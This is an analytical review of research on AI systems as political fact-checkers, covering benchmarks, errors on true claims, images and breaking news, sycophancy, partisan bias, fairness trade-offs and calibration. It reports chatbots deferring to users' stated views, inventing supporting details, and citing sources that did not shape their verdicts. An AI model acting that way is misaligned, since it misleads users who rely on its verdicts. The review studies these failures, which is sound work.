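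Poor evidence can also make a model less accurate than no evidence. In tests that included collections of climate claims, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that replacing the passages a search returned with the correct ones raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. A leading commercial model did worse with the search results than with the claim alone. Models don't always use good evidence either. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that they often kept their verdict after the researchers removed the passages that supported it. A source cited under an AI verdict may therefore have had no influence on the verdict.

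### Claims that nobody has checked

Nearly all benchmarks use claims that were settled long ago, which gives models an advantage over fact-checkers working on today's news. In April 2020 Facebook was removing posts that said COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory, but in May 2021 it allowed them again because scientists and officials had begun to take the possibility seriously. A model that gets this claim right today may have assessed the evidence, or may only be repeating later accounts of the debate from its training data.

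In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) use this example to introduce their attempt to measure the advantage. They took 2,513 AVeriTeC claims with true-or-false labels, removed any evidence from fact-checking websites, and dated the remaining pages where possible. Given no evidence, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged 75.3% of the claims correctly. Its accuracy rose to 78.2% with evidence dated no later than the claim, and to 84.4% when it could also read undated and later pages.

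Part of the last increase comes from missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan found no page they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read. On the remaining claims, the extra pages raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Perhaps more worrying, evidence that a fact-checker could have read at the time improved the model's score by only about three points, from 75.3% to 78.2%.

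Hindsight inflates the 75.3% figure. In another experiment, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and asked the model to judge it from memory. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it rated the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine as certainly true, but as certainly false once the country and the disease were no longer named. Hiding the names makes any claim harder to check, but GPT-2, an old model trained before almost all of the events, showed no such fall. Most of the drop therefore probably occurred because the model could no longer match the claims to events it had learned about in training.

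A score of 0.90 on PolitiFact's scale is too high to expect for a claim that nobody has checked. The true figure presumably lies between GPT-4o's 0.26 from memory and its 0.76 with web search, and will vary with how much has already been published on the subject. The 0.76 is probably too high because 46% of those answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim, and others may have relied on Snopes or FactCheck.org. The 0.26 may be too low because a search can turn up a government report even if no journalist has yet compared it with the claim.

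DeVerna and colleagues told their models to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant. When the matching summary was missing, the models often chose one of PolitiFact's labels anyway.

### Six labels or two

PolitiFact's scale also makes the models look worse than a true-or-false test would. When PolitiFact has rated a claim Pants on Fire, a model that answers False is close enough for most purposes, but it scores no better than one that answers True.

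Requiring a match with PolitiFact's exact label can greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a checker always placed claims in the correct half of the scale (True, Mostly True and Half True form the upper half) but picked at random among that half's three labels. It would agree with PolitiFact on about a third of the 6,137 claims and have a macro F1 of about 0.33, slightly better than any standard model working from memory. A score of 0.3 could come from a model with very little knowledge, or from one that can separate roughly true claims from roughly false ones but can't reproduce PolitiFact's finer distinctions.

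DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had to choose between true and false. But when it had to choose among all six PolitiFact labels, its accuracy ranged from 10% on True claims to 47% on Mostly True ones.

With only two labels, by contrast, a high accuracy percentage can mean little. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and the researchers used the same claims to choose the cut-off between true and false. They left out the claims rated Half True, which are hard to place on either side.

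GPT-5.4 correctly identified 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims and 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones, for a macro F1 of 0.725. Its overall accuracy works out to about 88%, but 91% of the claims were false or mostly false, so a program that called everything false would have been more accurate. Because so few claims were true, most of GPT-5.4's "true" verdicts were wrong (about 180 of roughly 310).

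### What the 2026 tests measured

The study by DeVerna and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, when the models it tested were more than a year old. Several other tests cover newer models, but none repeats the study's six-label design, so their scores can't be compared with its scores to show how much models have improved.

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a test from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write and rate on X. They used GPT-5.5 to turn notes from 2025 into separate true and false claims about politics and finance, in five languages. When they judged a sample of the claims themselves, they agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so even a perfect checker would be marked wrong on some claims.

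Grok 4.3, a 2026 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a macro F1 of 0.54 when it answered at once, 0.72 when it could reason first and 0.84 when it could search the web. On political claims in English, it reached 0.86 with search. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, scored 0.68, 0.67 and 0.78 under the same three conditions.

These results change two conclusions one might draw from the older models. Search now helps a Gemini model, so the earlier failure seems to have been specific to Gemini 2.0 or to how Google had set up its search. Reasoning without evidence helped Grok a great deal, although it had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and made two open models worse. But lookup remains a problem, because a model searching the web in 2026 can find the articles that X's volunteers cited in 2025, and perhaps later fact-checks of the same posts.

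*LiveFact* (2026) comes closer to testing fresh news by using recent claims and evidence from a fixed point in time. GPT-5.2 correctly identified 83% of 1,390 false claims from November 2025 when given evidence that contradicted them. Most of its errors were refusals to rule when the evidence was good enough. The 83% figure covers only false claims, so it doesn't measure how often the model judges true claims to be false.

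*Althea* (2026) made a much smaller comparison, testing several consumer AI products on ten claims. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, got all ten right, Google's AI Mode missed one, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, missed two. Ten claims are too few to rank the products, because a checker that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about once in nine tries.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots made false claims themselves, rather than how well they judged politicians' statements. In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,135 questions about news and politics to four chatbots with web search available. The researchers broke each answer into separate factual claims and checked them.

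| Model | Answers with no false claim | Checkable claims per answer | Share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.1% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

The length of the answers affects the ranking. A smaller share of Grok's claims were false than of Claude's, but Grok had the lowest share of error-free answers because each answer contained more claims. The errors were often precise and hard to spot. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes how Gemini reported that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. A mistake like that can easily appear in the reasons for a verdict even when the label is right.

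Nearly 36% of chatbot answers about the midterm elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's announcement leads with the finding that 90% of the answers were flawed, a figure that also counts partisan slant and poor sources.

Wilde and colleagues built an AI system from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 to do the grading. They compared it with human experts on about 300 claims, where its macro F1 was 0.69 out of a possible 1. It tended to reject claims that the experts accepted, but a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and judged 60% of them correct or at least arguable. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.39 where 1 would be perfect agreement.

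Among those 300 claims, the grader rejected about a quarter of the ones the experts accepted. It rejected less than 5% of claims across the whole benchmark, so the test claims were evidently much harder than typical ones, and its error rate on typical claims is uncertain. That uncertainty matters a lot when chatbots differ by only a few percentage points per claim. Because the grader is partly GPT-5.5, it may also accept some of the false claims that GPT-5.5 makes, though ChatGPT's lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

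A later study of a different kind of question also found ChatGPT more accurate than Claude. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI products to voters' questions about the 2026 midterms. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Registration deadlines are among the easiest political facts to check, but they change, and an old web page can give last year's date.

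None of these tests of verdicts included the next generation of models, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. These models will probably do better than GPT-4o did, both from memory and when searching. Nobody has yet published their scores on PolitiFact's six labels, or how often they wrongly flag the ordinary true statements that fact-checkers seldom check. It is also unknown how often they are right about a claim in the hours before a human fact-checker rules on it, when readers have the most reason to ask.

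## Which claims AI systems get wrong

An AI checker's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of claim, so its overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular verdict is right. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages that human fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-3.5 misjudged 5.2% of German claims from after 2019 that expressed an opinion about health. It misjudged 67.6% of Serbian claims from before 2019 that stated a fact about the economy or the environment, a higher error rate than a coin toss would give.

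### True claims ruled false

In most tests on written claims, models are better at spotting falsehoods than at recognising true statements. GPT-5.4 showed this pattern on claims checked by PolitiFact, and the gap was wider for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which identified 92% of the false or mostly false claims but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. The average misleadingness score was 0.73 for true claims and 0.91 for false ones, so no cut-off could have separated them cleanly.

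*Take (No) Chances* (Vziatysheva and Makhortykh, 2024) tested five open models on three similar-sounding claims about migration in Switzerland. All five always rejected the claim that nearly half of the country's foreigners are unemployed, which is false by a wide margin. But about 90% of their answers rejected the true claim that nearly half of the country's unemployed people are foreigners. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 called all three claims false every time, yet it had the best overall score, 66.7%, because two of the three were false.

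A single true claim is weak evidence, and counting this one as true requires a somewhat generous reading. Foreigners made up 53% of registered unemployed people at the end of 2023, but about 45% under an international definition that includes people who haven't registered.

The tendency to rule true claims false probably has several causes. Fact-checkers mostly publish on false claims, so a model trained on their articles may learn that claims sent for checking are usually false. A single contrary fact can also refute a claim, whereas confirming one takes evidence for every part. Models also seem more likely to answer "false" when they don't recognise the event, as Lu and Setiawan found when they hid the names in each claim.

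### Facts, opinions and languages

All five models that Saju and colleagues tested did worse on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions. The last column below shows each model's accuracy multiplied by the share of claims it gave a verdict on.

| Model | Accuracy on factual claims | Accuracy on opinions | Claims with no verdict | Right verdicts as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
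| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% | 43.0% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 77.1% | 16.6% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% | 10.4% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% | 25.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% | 36.7% | 34% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when it gave a verdict, but it declined so often that the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged more claims correctly in total.

GPT-3.5 sorted the claims, and it counted any claim that expressed a belief, an evaluation or a subjective interpretation as an opinion. That covered 60% of the claims, so many of the "opinions" must be checkable assertions in opinionated language. Saju and colleagues suspect that models judge by tone and plausibility. A heated claim sounds false, and in a fact-checker's archive it usually is, whereas a false statement in dry language lacks that cue. In a regression on GPT-3.5's answers that controlled for the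 verdict label, opinions had 2.7 times lower odds of error, so GPT-3.5 did not do better on opinions just because more of them were false.

The evidence on statistics is mixed. Struß and colleagues say that models verify numerical claims less well than other claims, but Saju and colleagues found that including a number in a claim made no significant difference by itself. The subject of the claim did matter. GPT-3.5 misjudged 37.1% of claims about the economy and environment and 21.9% of claims about health. Perhaps the difficulty lies more in what a number measures than in the number itself. In the Swiss example, "half of foreigners are unemployed" and "half of the unemployed are foreigners" contain the same fraction but apply it to different groups, and a model has to distinguish the two.

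GPT-3.5's error rates also varied widely by language, from 12.5% in Dutch and 17.1% in German to 41.9% in Polish, 46% in Arabic and 49.9% in Serbian. The usual explanation is that models are trained on less text in some languages, though Arabic has many times more speakers than Dutch. Fact-checkers in different countries also choose different claims and label them differently, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language. Testing the same claims in two languages is fairer, and Vziatysheva and Makhortykh cite work by Quelle and Bovet in which models did better when the researchers translated the claims into English.

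A search tool can make up for what a model doesn't know only if someone has written about the subject. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four chatbots about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and rated the credibility of the sources the chatbots cited. All four cited a smaller share of credible sources for local claims than for health claims. The gap was largest for Alibaba's Qwen Chat, at 66% for local claims and 90% for health claims. Less credible sources don't always lead to a wrong verdict, but they make one more likely.

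### Breaking news, pictures and wars

Saju and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 were more accurate on claims dated after their training cut-off than on earlier ones, though one would expect the reverse. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.5% for GPT-4o and from 66.1% to 79.8% for GPT-3.5. Their training data may still have covered some of the events, since OpenAI may have updated the models after the official cut-off and a new claim can concern an old event. If the later claims were also more often false, a model that tends to answer "false" would have scored better on them even without information about recent events.

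Claims that are still spreading are harder to judge. In August 2024 ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). A year later they repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined. NewsGuard connects the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events. Correct answers presumably became more common too, since the share of responses that neither repeated the claim nor declined to answer rose from 51% to 65%.

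The error rate for 11 chatbots was above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). An ordinary user who asks a neutral question would probably see fewer errors, because some of NewsGuard's prompts are leading questions and others imitate a person who wants to spread a false claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it includes these prompts because people use chatbots in these ways too.

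Search can mislead a model because it finds widespread claims, and in the first hours of a story these may be rumours. Some people also plant false pages for chatbots to find. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a story spread that China had flown military aid to Iran. NewsGuard judged it false, but News.com.au, an Australian site with NewsGuard's top score of 100, had published it, so a chatbot that relied on reputable outlets would have repeated it.

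In February 2026 Full Fact, the British fact-checking organisation, began testing chatbots on claims it was checking. Just before publishing each article, its reporters put a neutrally worded question to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. In an August analysis, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months. By a count of its list, 32 concerned images or video.

In many of these errors the models accepted fakes, whereas on written claims they erred by rejecting true ones. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israeli missile defences. But Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. In one error on a written claim, Grok denied that Reform UK, a right-wing party, had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

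Full Fact repeated its questions after publishing, and the models often corrected their answers, citing its articles. Six of the 39 errors came from this later round. In one, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor of New York.

The list doesn't give an error rate because Full Fact did not publish how many questions it asked. The companies also objected to the method. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when there were published fact-checks for Gemini to find. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image files. This matters a lot because a model that can't open a link has to judge a picture it hasn't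 seen from the words around it. But people who paste a link into a chatbot put it in the same position.

The tests by Saju and colleagues can't show this weakness, because the researchers removed 5,204 claims that depended on images or video. It shows up in wars, such as the one between Israel and Iran in June 2025, when an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed the 312 replies they received. Before volunteers attached a correction to the post, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute. It also reported that the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, although the only text was "Tel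 Aviv" in Arabic.

Grok also said that a fake video of collapsing buildings was real, based on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about Iranian strikes. The reports confirmed that strikes had happened, but not that the video showed one. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

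The same problems returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ChatGPT and Grok both misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage from Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact, and ChatGPT supplied a street name and the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted it. Grok again missed some fakes but also relied on people who had caught them. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations in those weeks. These mentions don't show how often Grok was right when no fact-check existed.

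### The asker's wording and the speaker's name

A checker should give the same verdict whoever asks, but language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 general-knowledge questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 wordings. The most damaging wording presented the wrong answer as something "we think" and asked what "we" think the answer is. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Some of that drop may come from models taking the question literally, since the user had just told them what "we" think. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. The user's own expertise made little difference.

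*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that the same false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when the user asserted it. Deferring to an expert isn't mere flattery, because an expert's word is some evidence. But it is a problem in fact-checking, where the checker has to test claims that often come from prominent sources.

The few studies of political facts found weaker effects. Vziatysheva and Makhortykh added pro- or anti-immigration sentiments to some of their questions, and accuracy hardly changed (60.7% with a left-leaning prompt, 62.9% with a right-leaning one and 58.3% with a neutral one). Answers were less accurate when the user claimed to be a journalist (53.7%) than when the user said nothing about themselves (66.7%), for no obvious reason. Vykopal and colleagues found that chatbots' sources were almost equally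 credible whether the user was checking a claim or believed it. The opinions chatbots give on policy are easier to change. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models shifted their commentary in response to the user's stated view or political identity. A model's sensitivity to one didn't predict its sensitivity to the other.

Naming the speaker can also change a verdict. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) includes an experiment on 3,547 statements by Democrats and Republicans that PolitiFact had rated either True or False. The researchers gave models the statement alone, then added the speaker's name, the party or both. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 70.6% with the name and 69.6% with the party. GPT-3.5's fell from 64.5% to 59.7% with the party, with a larger drop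 for Republicans' statements than for Democrats'. Meta's Llama 2 answered 73% of the time when given only the statement, but less than 4% of the time when also given the party.

The speaker's name may legitimately help a model by clarifying what the statement refers to. It could also help the model recall PolitiFact's ruling or guess from the speaker's reputation. Such guessing can raise overall accuracy but be unfair to an unreliable politician's true statements.

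Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found a larger effect, though they measured agreement with statements rather than verdicts on their truth. They had four models rate 4,800 statements and changed only the supposed author. DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when the supposed author was "a person", and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support Beijing's position, so it was assessing whether the author fitted a stereotype instead of assessing the argument.

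Labels on the evidence can have a similar effect. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), researchers swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on a small model's evidence without changing the texts or source names, and some verdicts changed. They argue that the model should instead keep its verdict but become less confident in it.

### Whether the errors favour one party

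Much of the evidence that models lean left concerns their opinions. *IssueBench* (2025) compared the stances models took in writing tasks with those of American voters, and found every model closer to Democrats on at least 17 of 20 issues. A model can favour a higher minimum wage and still report the current one correctly. Other evidence does not show a left lean. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that before the 2024 European elections, ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties more than any others when answering neutral questions. Neither result shows which side's true claims an AI fact-checker will reject.

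Just Facts, an American public policy research institute, tried to measure false answers directly. Its president, James Agresti, described the study in *Artificial Ignorance*, an August 2026 article in Issues & Insights. Issues & Insights is an opinion site founded by former editorial writers at Investor's Business Daily, and it asks for donations as an outlet unafraid of "being targeted by the left".

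The institute wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each meant to elicit a falsehood that it associated with the left or the right. One asks whether government funding per college student has risen since 2000, after inflation. It has, and the institute traces the opposite belief to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, who had left out federal money. Another asks whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country, as Donald Trump has incorrectly said.

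| Model | Right answers where the falsehood is from the left | Right answers where the falsehood is from the right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 75% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84% | 73% |

Just Facts strengthened the study by setting its plan before asking any questions, using new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't cater to a known user, and publishing every question and answer. Agresti also reports that only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. If no model leaned either way and the four comparisons were independent, there would still be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one such result.

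A critic would first object to the choice of questions. The percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers fit a set of 67 questions aimed at falsehoods from the left and 33 aimed at falsehoods from the right. Unequal numbers don't bias a percentage, but the two groups may not be equally hard. If the institute knew more obscure facts that embarrass the left, ChatGPT would do worse on those questions even if it had no political lean. Uscinski and Butler made the same complaint about PolitiFact's choice of statements.

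The critic could also dispute some of the answers that Just Facts counts as correct. One question asks whether the total death rate in the main COVID-19 vaccine trials was higher in the vaccine group or the placebo group. Claude answered "vaccine", which Just Facts scored as a falsehood from the right because the correct choice was "about the same". Yet Issues & Insights itself gives the vaccine group's death rate as 13% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude's answer was therefore literally correct, though it was a poor guide to vaccine safety.

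Evidence from other sources is patchy. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a GPT model rejected misinformation about Germany's far-right party, the AfD, more often than misinformation about other parties, even when it knew little about the subject. It rejected misinformation about the far-left party Die Linke almost as often, and the researchers call the pattern a political bias but allow for other explanations. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a small Llama model asked to write passages supporting claims about Trump responded that it could not. A fact-checking system that relies on a model to argue both sides would then get arguments for only one. DeVerna and colleagues also found that the web pages search models cite have left-leaning audiences.

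Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether a model favours one party. In the PolitiFact experiment in *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, GPT-4 correctly judged 70.7% of Republicans' statements and 63.2% of Democrats' when no speaker was named. This gap doesn't show that it favoured Republicans, because GPT-4 was much better at recognising false statements, and 62% of the Republicans' statements were false, against 44% of the Democrats'. If "false positives" in the paper's results means false statements that the model accepted, GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 67% of the Republicans' true statements and 61% of the Democrats'. Even that difference might arise because the Republicans' true statements sounded less likely.

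How biased a model appears also depends on whose verdicts are used as the answer key. PolitiFact's archive can't show whether Republicans made more false statements than Democrats, or whether PolitiFact picked more of their doubtful ones or judged them more harshly. If PolitiFact were too harsh on Republicans, a model that copied its verdicts would look fair, and a fair model would look biased in their favour. The same problem would arise with a key from Just Facts. A key that both sides accepted before seeing any results would be more convincing, and one way to get it is to use politically balanced crowds like those Allen and colleagues recruited.

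### Equal error rates or equally reliable verdicts

People could agree on which claims are true and still disagree about what counts as fair. Suppose a checker correctly labels 90% of false claims and 90% of true ones, whichever party the speaker belongs to. It judges 100 claims from each of two parties, and more of Party A's are false.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 20 |
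| True claims | 60 | 80 |
| False claims ruled false | 36 | 18 |
| True claims ruled false (false alarms) | 6 | 8 |
| All "false" verdicts | 42 | 26 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 86% | 69% |

The checker makes each kind of error at the same rate for both parties, but its "false" verdicts are wrong almost a third of the time for Party B and about a seventh of the time for Party A. The gap would be smaller with the base rates in the PolitiFact experiment, where 62% of Republican claims and 44% of Democratic claims were false. About 94% of "false" verdicts on Republicans would then be right, and 88% of those on Democrats.

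The reason is easiest to see in odds. Let *p* be the share of a party's checked claims that are false, *t* the share of false claims that the checker catches, and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly rules false. Then:

odds that a "false" verdict is right = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *t* / *f*

*t*/*f* is 9 for both parties. The odds that a claim from Party A is false start at 40 to 60 and rise to 6 to 1, or 86%, once the checker rates it false. For Party B they start at 20 to 80 and rise to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. To make the verdicts equally reliable, *t*/*f* for Party B would have to rise from 9 to 24. If the checker still caught 90% of Party B's false claims, it could wrongly reject only 3.75% of its true ones, compared with 10% for Party A. A truthful politician from Party A would then be more than two and a half times as likely to have a claim wrongly rejected as one from Party B.

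The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that if Party A makes false claims at a higher rate than Party B, and a checker's "false" verdicts are equally reliable for both, then its rate of false alarms or its rate of misses must differ between them. The exception is a checker that never raises a false alarm, since all its "false" verdicts would be right. But its "true" verdicts would still be less reliable for Party A unless it also caught every false claim.

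Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people who did not reoffend, the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

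Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 for systems that give probabilities. Suppose a checker gives each claim a probability of being false, and is well calibrated for each party, so that 70% of the claims it rates at 70% really are false. The average probability across a party's claims must then equal the party's base rate, *p*. Call the average *x* for the claims that are false and *y* for those that are true:

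*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Equal treatment would mean that the average probability given to true claims, *x*, is the same for both parties, and so is the average given to false claims, *y*. The left side of the second equation would then be the same for both parties, so *p* would have to be too. The only exception is a perfect checker, for which *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, leaving the left side undefined.

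Truthful politicians want the same risk of being wrongly flagged as their opponents, while readers want a "false" label to be equally reliable whoever wrote the post. To make the label equally reliable, a platform would have to demand stronger evidence before ruling against Party B, so it might flag a sentence from one politician and pass the same sentence from another. Better models can reduce this conflict by making fewer errors, but as long as some errors remain, someone has to choose between the two goals.

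The base rate in these formulas also covers only the claims that somebody chose to check. If users began submitting only Party B's most dubious statements and its base rate rose to 40%, the gap between 86% and 69% would disappear, even though neither the politicians nor the checker had changed.

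## Whether an AI system's confidence signals its errors

An AI checker's mistakes would matter less if it could show which of its verdicts to doubt, because readers could double-check those and accept the rest. A system can express how confident it is in several ways, and for the same verdict, one may indicate high confidence and another low.

A developer can prompt a model to rate its confidence as a percentage or on a scale from 1 to 10. The model generates this rating by predicting likely text, as it does the rest of its answer, so the rating may not match how often the model is right. A developer can also measure confidence from the probability the model gives each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For example, the model might give "false" a probability of 0.97 just before writing its verdict. This method works better for one-word verdicts than for paragraphs, in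 which a model can phrase the same verdict in many ways. Chatbot users normally can't see these probabilities.

Users can look for signs of a system's confidence in wording such as "probably false", or in a refusal to give a verdict. They can also ask the same question several times. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer may vary. If eight answers out of ten are "false", one could treat the system's confidence that the claim is false as 80%.

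### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a system gives 100 verdicts, each with 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. Its calibration error is 20 percentage points, the gap between its 90% confidence and its 70% accuracy. When a system uses many confidence levels, researchers usually sort its verdicts into bands of similar confidence and calculate the gap in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts.

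The Brier score rates each verdict separately and averages the results. Each verdict scores (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability that the verdict is right, and *o* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the example, each right verdict scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the system had given a probability of 70% every time, it would have scored 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The overconfident system scored no better than if it had given 50% every time, which expresses complete uncertainty and would also score 0.25.

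Researchers also use a measure called AUROC, because neither of the other two shows by itself how well a system's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 means it doesn't separate them at all.

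The checker described earlier, which gives 98% confidence for fifty verdicts and 78% for another forty, has an AUROC of 0.76 and a Brier score of 0.088. If it gave 89% for all ninety, its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and its Brier score would worsen to 0.099.

### Stated confidence on hard questions

Recent models' stated confidence can be informative on easy questions but nearly useless on hard ones. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) includes a test of five models on medical questions, 200 from each of three collections. On one of the easier collections, three models had an AUROC above 0.8, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. On the hardest, made up of specialist questions, the five scored between 0.41 and 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lowest, at 0.41, which means it tended to be slightly more confident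 when it was wrong.

Some of the figures for the easier questions are imprecise because the models made few mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 96% of one collection right, so its AUROC there depends on only eight errors. This doesn't affect the hardest collection, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 59% wrong. Political claims may differ from medical questions, and these models had no web search. But the same pattern in political fact-checking would be a problem, because readers most need a warning about the hard claims.

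Other signals may indicate errors better than the confidence a model states. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) combines token probabilities with a measure of whether the model's reasoning is consistent. On three fact-checking datasets, the combined signal had a lower calibration error than stated confidence. The paper's system used the signal to decide whether to answer at once or search for evidence first, and it outperformed existing methods by up to 15.2% on false claims. A company that runs a chatbot could calculate such a score and show it to users, who can't calculate it themselves.

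### The confidence paradox

Declining to give a verdict can also be a sign of doubt. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated plainly true or false. In three of the four versions of the test, the researchers added a simple question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language. In the fourth, they told the model to act as a professional fact-checker. None of the models could search the web.

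The study is known for a "confidence paradox", in which small models were more confident but less accurate than large ones. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only around 60% of those verdicts were right. Up to 89% of GPT-4o's definite verdicts were right, but with some prompts it gave one on fewer than 40% of claims.

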